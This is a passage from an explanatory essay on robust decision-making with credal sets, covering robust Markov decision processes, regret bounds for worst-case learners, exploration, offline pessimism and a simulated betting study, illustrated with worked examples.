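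Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, studies how hard it is to determine exactly whether some policy guarantees at least a given value when the sets are described by linear inequalities. If Nature chooses separately for every state and action, one can check a proposed policy quickly, and an algorithm that improves the policy step by step finds the best one in polynomial time for any fixed discount factor. If the discount factor can vary with the problem, a fast general method would also solve parity games, a class of games on graphs. Whether a fast algorithm exists for parity games is a long-standing open question. If Nature's choices for a state's actions are linked, Pérez shows only that a computer can answer the question with a reasonable amount of memory, though it may take a very long time.

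### Between free and fixed

Several kinds of credal set limit Nature's freedom without making the problem intractable. One allows only a certain number of departures from the agent's best model, an idea researchers call "lightning does not strike twice". If at most three of the courier's ten crossings can have the low probability of 91% and the rest have 95%, her guarantee is 0.526, compared with 0.389 when all ten can be bad. She can still plan backwards if she includes the number of departures left in the state, which quadruples the number of states when the limit is three. But she has to be able to tell when a departure has happened, or she won't know which state she is in.

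Another approach, r-rectangularity, builds all the transition probabilities from a few unknown distributions, or factors. The probabilities for each state and action are a fixed weighted average of the factors, and Nature chooses each factor independently. Many states can share a factor, but the problem is still solvable if losses depend only on the current state and action, because the version of a factor that is worst in one state is then worst in every state that uses it.

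For the same reason, sharing a factor doesn't protect the agent. Nature can do as much harm with one version for all the states as with a separate version for each. Sharing does help with estimation, because there are fewer unknowns and the same data can give a narrower set for each. These sets also can't represent the coin that leads to two states, where whatever hurts the agent in one state helps her in the other. Such links help a cautious planner most, but they also make the robust Bellman equation fail.

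For a small problem, she can sometimes keep such a link by calculating each case separately, as the courier does with her chances in each possible wind. For a large one, she may have to accept the rectangular guarantee as a lower bound and test the resulting policy in environments she considers realistic. If the policy does much better than its guarantee in all of them, much of the caution probably comes from the shape of the set.

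## Can a worst-case agent learn?

The conservation group and the courier already had credal sets to plan with, but some agents have to learn about the world by acting in it. If such an agent expects the worst from anything it hasn't tried, it may never try anything new and so never get the evidence that would correct its pessimism.

### The arm nobody pulls

Suppose a gambler has 100 rounds on a machine with two arms. (Researchers call such problems bandits, after the old name for slot machines.) The left arm pays 0.5 every time. She knows nothing about the right arm except that each pull pays between 0 and 1. If she always pulls the left arm, she gets 50. If she tries the right arm once, it might pay 0, so she is guaranteed only 49.5, and under maximin she never tries it.

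One reason is that her set allows the right arm to pay 1 today and 0 ever after, so she could learn nothing from a good result. But she would refuse even if she knew that the right arm pays the same amount every time. A single pull would then reveal that amount, but it could be 0, so the plan still guarantees only 49.5. A gambler who thinks all amounts are equally likely expects about 62 from trying the arm once and then keeping to the better one. Minimax regret also favours a try, because a wasted pull loses at most 0.5, while ignoring an arm that pays 1 forgoes 50.

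So the worry is correct about a maximin agent with a single credal set that leaves the new option completely open. Infra-Bayesian agents can avoid the problem because they divide their weight among several partial models. Suppose the gambler gives a weight of $w$ to the model "the right arm always pays at least 0.8" and the rest to a model that allows any payoffs from that arm. She considers pulling the right arm until it pays less than 0.8, and then pulling the left arm for good. This guarantees 80 under the favourable model and 49.5 under the other, so she prefers it to the left arm if

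$$80\,w+49.5\,(1-w)>50,$$

which holds when $w$ is above about 1.6%. With only 10 rounds she would need a weight of 14%, and with 1,000 rounds less than 0.2%. The price of a try stays at one bad pull, while the possible gain grows with the number of rounds.

To try the arm, a patient agent therefore needs only a slight suspicion that it is good. But if no model on her list implies anything favourable about the arm, she won't pull it however many rounds she has. Maximin itself gives her no reason to explore, so whether she does depends on which partial models she starts with.

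Learning is harder still under the worst-state rule, which values an arm by the lowest payoff it could ever give. After one unlucky pull, no later success can raise the arm's value. In 1994, Matthias Heger published a worst-case version of Q-learning, a standard method for learning the values of actions. The more recent results below use worst expectations instead, so good and bad luck average out.

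### What to measure the learner against

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study an agent that chooses an action $a$ in each round, sees an observation and receives a reward $r$ between 0 and 1. A partial model $M$ gives a credal set $M(a)$ for every action. The reward that an action guarantees is

$$f^M(a)=\min_{P\in M(a)}\mathbb{E}_P[r].$$

Over $T$ rounds, the agent's learning regret against $M$ is

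$$\max_{\mu\,\models\, M}\Big(T\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]\Big),$$

where $\mu\models M$ means that the environment $\mu$ always stays within the sets that $M$ allows. Nature can change its choice from round to round and respond to what the agent did earlier. If the right arm always pays at least 0.8, for example, the standard for 100 rounds is 80, and a gambler who never leaves the left arm has a learning regret of 30.

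As in Kosoy's forecasting theorem, several models can be true at once. An agent with low regret against all of them does about as well as the best guarantee that any true model gives. It therefore does better in a favorable environment, provided that at least one model on its list describes what makes the environment favorable.

A more demanding standard is the best fixed policy in hindsight, given what Nature actually did. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, show why this is too much to ask when decisions come in steps. Imagine a combination lock with $H$ binary digits. In each episode the player enters the digits one at a time and gets a high reward only if all of them match a fixed code. An opponent scrambles the states she passes through, so nothing tells her before the end whether she is on the right path. She has to search among $2^H$ codes,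 which is more than a billion for 30 digits. Someone who knew the code would get the high reward every time. Over $K$ episodes, the worst-case regret in hindsight is therefore at least of order

$$\min\big\{\sqrt{2^H K},\,K\big\},$$

so it keeps growing in proportion to $K$ until the number of episodes is comparable to the number of codes.

Tian and colleagues instead compare the learner with the minimax value of the game, which is what she could guarantee if she knew the rules. This value is much lower than what the code would bring, because the opponent who scrambles the states could also keep the reward from her. They present matching it as a more modest goal, but a maximin agent gives up nothing by adopting that goal, since it was only trying to maximise the guarantee. A critic of maximin can fairly answer that the agent has learned to do well only by its own low standard.

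### How fast the shortfall shrinks

In Tian and colleagues' setting, the learner plays $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each and sees the states and rewards but not the opponent's actions. Nature in a robust Markov decision process is an opponent of this kind. Even with unlimited data, the learner can't work out how the states change, because the changes depend on actions she never sees.

For each state, Tian and colleagues' algorithm keeps an estimate of how much the learner can still get, deliberately set too high where she has rarely been. It also keeps a running score for each action and picks actions at random, favouring those with good scores. The optimistic estimates make her visit neglected states, and the randomness protects her against an opponent who has studied her past play. Ignoring logarithmic factors, her regret against the minimax value grows no faster than $K^{2/3}$, however many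 actions the opponent has. Tian and colleagues believed this was the first bound in this setting to grow more slowly than $K$. The algorithm also runs quickly.

Appel and Kosoy lowered the growth of total regret from the two-thirds power of the number of episodes to the square root. If we ignore all other factors, total regret over a million episodes falls from 10,000 to 1,000, and average regret per episode falls from 1% to 0.1% of the maximum reward. Halving the average takes eight times as many episodes at the two-thirds rate and four times as many at the square-root rate.

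The other factors matter too, though. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, Appel and Kosoy's bound is of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$ for $T$ episodes. Scaled to the same range of rewards, the earlier bound is of order $H(SA)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. The new bound is smaller only when $T$ exceeds roughly $S^7A$, which is 40 million episodes for 10 states and 4 actions. These are upper limits without their constants, so we can't tell from them which algorithm would do better in practice.

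The method learns partial models directly. It makes forecasts by running an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecast lies outside the set that hypothesis allows. The algorithm sets the forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can then keep winning forever, so the forecasts must come to agree with every true hypothesis. Each round can add at most 1 to the total forecasting error. With a million hypotheses, there is a 99% probability that the total stays below about 19, however many rounds there are.

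A forecast can agree with a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. Suppose the hypothesis is that an arm gives a reward of at least 0.7, and the actual reward is 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis, but an agent that relied on it would always receive less than it expected. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever the forecast reward exceeds the actual reward.

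Step-by-step problems have infinitely many possible hypotheses, and they work with a much smaller class. In each state, a hypothesis in this class recommends one action and puts a lower limit on the expected sum of that action's immediate reward and a value assigned to the next state. It allows anything to happen after any other action. Every robust decision process in their setting has a stand-in from this class that is true whenever the process is, and an agent that does well against the stand-in also does well against the original. So the learner only has to find one action in each state that guarantees a high enough expected sum.

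Nobody knows how to run the algorithm efficiently, which is a serious practical defect. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm achieves square-root regret.

### What slows the step-by-step methods

*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces the two-thirds rate to changes in the opponent's policy. It uses a stricter standard, which counts only the policies the opponent actually played. If the opponent never changes, this standard is the best response in hindsight. The paper's algorithm adapts to how much the opponent varies, so its regret grows with $\sqrt K$ against a fixed opponent and with $K^{2/3}$ at worst.

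*Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the earlier algorithm can't beat the two-thirds rate in the worst case if it restarts its estimates on a fixed schedule. Old observations make the estimates slow to change. Suppose a state gives the learner a loss of 0 for 990,000 episodes and then a loss of 1 in each of the next 10,000. A running average of the losses has risen only to 0.01 by the end. Over the bad period, the estimates passed back to the previous step add up to less than 100, while the real loss is 10,000. The learner can forget old data faster, but then it has less data with which to tell similar actions apart. If it remembers about $W$ episodes, slow adaptation adds about $W$ to the regret and noisy estimates add about $K/\sqrt W$. The two are equal at $W=K^{2/3}$, which gives the two-thirds rate.

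The second paper avoids this by using tables that each predict losses for every state. Its algorithm keeps a large collection of these tables, shifts weight towards those that fit whole episodes, and mixes their recommended actions differently in each state. This reduces the regret, measured by the stricter standard, to $\sqrt K$ against any opponent. But with 10 states, 5 steps and 1,000 episodes, the collection could contain up to about $10^{37}$ tables. Finding a fast algorithm with the same guarantee is still an open problem.

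Liu and colleagues also point out that Appel and Kosoy's guarantee doesn't carry over to their setting. Appel and Kosoy let Nature respond to the action the learner has just taken, and they measure regret against what the learner could guarantee under those conditions. In the earlier game with a prize behind one of two doors, the agent can guarantee nothing if Nature places the prize after seeing her pick, so every way of picking has zero regret. If Nature has to place the prize first, an agent who guesses badly has high regret. A stronger adversary makes the standard easier to meet, so a regret bound for a worst-case agent may be less impressive than it looks.

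Appel and Kosoy's bound also suggests that choosing hypotheses involves a trade-off between learning quickly and learning a better policy. An agent can merge states that differ in ways it doesn't understand and use a credal set to cover the differences. Any guarantee for the merged model still holds in the detailed world, but it is usually weaker than the guarantee from a finer model. In return, the agent learns faster. Merging states in pairs reduces the bound by a factor of about 2.8, because the bound grows with $S^{3/2}$.

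### Mistakes that can't be undone

All of these bounds assume that each episode starts afresh, so a mistake can spoil only the episode in which it happens. Suppose instead that pulling the right arm might break the gambler's machine, so that neither arm ever pays again. She still gives a weight of $w$ to the model in which the right arm always pays at least 0.8. In the other model, her first pull of that arm could now break the machine, so trying it guarantees nothing. Over $T$ rounds she compares $0.8\,T w$ for trying the arm with $0.5\,T$ for avoiding it, and tries it only if $w$ is above 62.5%. More rounds no longer lower this threshold, because the possible loss grows as fast as the possible gain.

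Expected-utility maximisation shares this weakness with maximin. An expected-utility maximiser who thought that the arm would either pay 0.8 for ever or break the machine would need the same 62.5%. No policy can have low learning regret in both cases. Kosoy gives a similar example, in which a first step leads to either permanent bliss or permanent misery.

The tiger example shows how little an agent may be able to learn before it is too late. The conservation group could try to estimate the yearly extinction risk without management by doing nothing for ten years. The population would have about a 43% chance of surviving if the yearly risk is 8%, and 11% if it is 20%. Survival would therefore favour the lower figure by only about four to one, and the population would have a 57% to 89% chance of dying out during the experiment.

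Theorists exclude such cases in several ways. They can assume that the problem resets after a fixed number of steps, as in the results above. They can also assume, as Kosoy does, that the agent can get from any state to any other. The group would meet this condition if it could reliably reintroduce tigers. The group might also learn without risk from other populations that have already gone without management. If none of these applies, the agent needs to know in advance which actions are safe, and it cannot get that knowledge from a learning theorem.

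### Opponents that may be real

In an adversarial bandit, unlike in the cases so far, an opponent may set the payoff of each arm in every round. The gambler sees only the payoff of the arm she pulls. Bidders in repeated auctions, transmitters that share a radio band and security patrols all face versions of this problem.

An opponent who can predict her pulls will put 0 on the arm she is about to choose and 1 on the other. After 100 rounds she has nothing, although one of the two arms would have given her at least 50, so she has to randomise. The usual method gives each arm a probability that rises with its past success, and corrects for how rarely she sees some arms. If she pulls an arm one time in ten and loses 0.6, she records a loss of 6. She records 0 for that arm in rounds when she pulls another, which makes the record right on average for every arm. With suitable settings, her total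 shortfall from the best single arm in hindsight grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

This gambler explores without any favourable partial model because the standard she tries to meet includes what the other arm would have paid. In problems with many steps, the same standard can still be met if the opponent controls only the rewards, and Tian and colleagues cite a bound for that case that grows with $\sqrt K$. The combination lock is hard because its opponent also controls how the states change.

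But hindsight can mislead when the opponent reacts. A bidder may find that lower bids would have won last month's auctions, but her rivals might have bid differently if she had bid lower. The guaranteed value doesn't depend on her rivals' bids staying the same.

Appel and Kosoy see a different limitation in adversarial learning theory, which lets the environment change between trials but usually needs a simple and exact description of what happens within each trial. They give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities give a fairly good description of its movements and the objects it handles, but people's behaviour may depend on how the robot has treated them. A partial model can use precise probabilities for the movements and objects, and a credal set for the people.

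Lim, Xu and Mannor (2013), in *Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, studied an environment where transitions can be arbitrary, even adversarial, in some parts and follow fixed probabilities in the rest. The learner doesn't know which parts are which. Their algorithm adapts to the adversarial parts, and its regret bound is similar to the one for an environment without them.

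Hostility can do a learning agent surprisingly little harm. A courier could assume that each valley has fixed odds of safe passage until her records contradict this. If 95 of her first 100 crossings of a valley are safe and only 60 of the next 100, fixed odds are no longer believable, and she can start to plan for the worst there. An adversary who wants to stay hidden has to behave like ordinary chance, so the courier can plan as if it were chance. She still suffers some losses before she notices an adversary, and she may mistake bad luck for one.

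Appel and Kosoy consider this setting very narrow, because each part of the environment either follows a single distribution or can do anything within a set the learner knows beforehand. In the journal version, *Reinforcement learning in robust markov decision processes*, Lim, Xu and Mannor write that how to find an appropriate set is a crucial and largely neglected question. The adaptive method answers part of this question, since the agent no longer has to decide in advance where it needs protection.

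### Learning from a fixed record

Pessimism about untried options handicaps an agent that can experiment. It is much easier to defend when the agent has to choose using old data and can't collect more.

Suppose a hospital has records for 101 treatments. Doctors gave one of them to 10,000 patients, and 60% recovered. They gave each of the others to only 25 patients, and each of these actually cures 50%. With 100 such small samples, the highest recovery rate among them will be around 75% by chance. If the hospital picks the treatment with the highest recorded recovery rate, it will almost certainly pick one of the worse ones.

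A pessimistic hospital compares lower limits instead. To be 95% sure that all 101 limits are correct, it can subtract 0.39 from the rate in each small sample and 0.02 from the rate in the large one. The established treatment then has a limit of 0.58. A rival could beat this only if all 25 of its patients recovered, which is extremely unlikely.

There is a short general argument for this. Let $v(a)$ be the true value of option $a$, let $[L(a),U(a)]$ be an interval that contains it, and let $\hat a$ be the option with the highest lower limit. If $a^*$ is the best option,

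$$v(a^*)-v(\hat a)\;\le\;U(a^*)-L(\hat a)\;\le\;U(a^*)-L(a^*).$$

A worst-case agent's possible loss depends only on how well the data cover the best option, not the others. But a single badly measured option can mislead an agent who picks the highest estimate.

This protection lowers the hospital's cure rate whenever a little-used treatment really is better. If one of them cures 80% of patients, the 25 who received it will probably show a recovery rate near 0.8 and a lower limit near 0.41, so the hospital stays with the established treatment, whose cure rate is 20 percentage points lower. With a fixed record, it never learns that the other treatment is better. If it could run a trial, it should do nearly the opposite and look first at treatments with high upper limits. The optimistic estimates in Tian and colleagues' algorithm have this effect.

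### Practising in a simulator

An agent can also avoid dangerous experiments by learning in a simulator. According to Appel and Kosoy, most research on reinforcement learning in robust decision processes assumes that the agent trains in a simulated environment and that the credal sets contain everything within some distance of it, in case the real world is slightly different.

For the tigers, the group would learn to do nothing if it trained on a simulator that set the yearly risk without management at 14%. If an adversary set the risk during training, it would choose 20%, and the group would learn to manage. Managing costs a little more than doing nothing if the true risk is 14%, and this extra cost of robustness is easy to overlook if one tests the group only against its adversary.

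An adversary that simply makes the trainee fail can also ruin the training. Suppose it picks mazes for a robot to practise on:

| | Robot's success rate | Best possible rate | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with no way out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maze with a long detour | 0.2 | 1 | **0.8** |
| Open room | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |

An adversary that minimises the robot's success picks the maze with no way out, where the robot has nothing to learn, while one that maximises regret picks the maze with the detour, where the robot can improve most. Savage's ladder had the same structure.

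Choosing by regret has its own drawbacks. If nearly all the rooms the robot will meet are open, it would do better on average to practise in those, even though each one offers less room for improvement. Training also can't remove all regret. In a maze with an unmarked fork and only one attempt, the robot can do no better than guess, while a player who knew the way would always succeed, so the regret stays at one half or more. Once the robot has reduced its regret below that level everywhere else, the adversary will keep picking this maze.

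### Caution when the evidence is free

The loss from not exploring is separate from the loss from choosing cautiously after the evidence is in. Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis (2023), in *Making decisions with evidential probability and objective Bayesian calibration inductive logics*, measured the second kind of loss in a computer simulation of a betting game. Simulated players with different decision rules watched four tosses of a coin of unknown bias and could then bet on the fifth. A random price $\delta$ between 0 and 1 fixed the stakes. A bet on heads won $1-\delta$ or lost $\delta$, a bet on tails won $\delta$ or lost $1-\delta$, and abstaining paid 0. Every player also saw the fifth toss, so players who abstained got the same information as those who bet.

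Radzvilas and colleagues ran 1,000 tests of 1,000 games for each setting, with chances of heads from 0.1 to 0.9. All players saw the same tosses and prices. One player was a Bayesian with a flat prior. The others formed a 50%, 95% or 99% confidence interval for the chance of heads and applied their rules to it as if it were a credal set.

The maximin player abstained most often and had the worst main score over the first 250 games. That score penalizes abstention by design, but the maximin player's simple payoffs were also among the lowest. The Hurwicz players that gave at least half the weight to the best case did best, and their results did not differ statistically significantly from the Bayesian player's. The minimax-regret player's payoffs were about as good as theirs. Radzvilas and colleagues report that the E-admissibility player also matched the leaders, which is odd because their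 definition of E-admissibility permits either bet when the price is inside the interval.

We can work out why maximin did badly. Its player abstains whenever the price is inside the interval, because either bet might then have a negative expected value. Let the interval be $m\pm w$ and the true chance of heads $q$. Compared with a player who knows $q$, the maximin player gives up an average of

$$(m-q)^2+w^2$$

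per game. A player who bets according to the midpoint, as the more optimistic Hurwicz players do, gives up only $(m-q)^2$. The minimax-regret player abstains only in the middle third of the interval, and the Hurwicz player with a weight of 1/4 on the best case abstains only in the middle half. For samples large enough that the errors are roughly normal, the expected losses relative to the midpoint player are:

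| | 50% interval | 95% interval | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurwicz, at least 1/2 on the best case | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimax regret | 1.05 | 1.43 | 1.74 |
| Hurwicz, 1/4 on the best case | 1.11 | 1.96 | 2.66 |
| Maximin | 1.45 | 4.84 | 7.63 |

This fits the simulation, where players generally did better with narrower intervals. It also shows that the maximin player learns. With a fair coin, 100 observed tosses and a 95% interval, the maximin player wins about 5% less than a fully informed player, compared with 1% less for the midpoint player. Doubling the number of tosses halves both losses. Most of maximin's extra loss comes from the width of the interval, so a maximin player who uses a 50% interval does nearly as well as the others.

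Caution had little chance of helping in this game because no bet could lose more than 1, the coin's bias never changed, and a player on a losing run could always keep betting.
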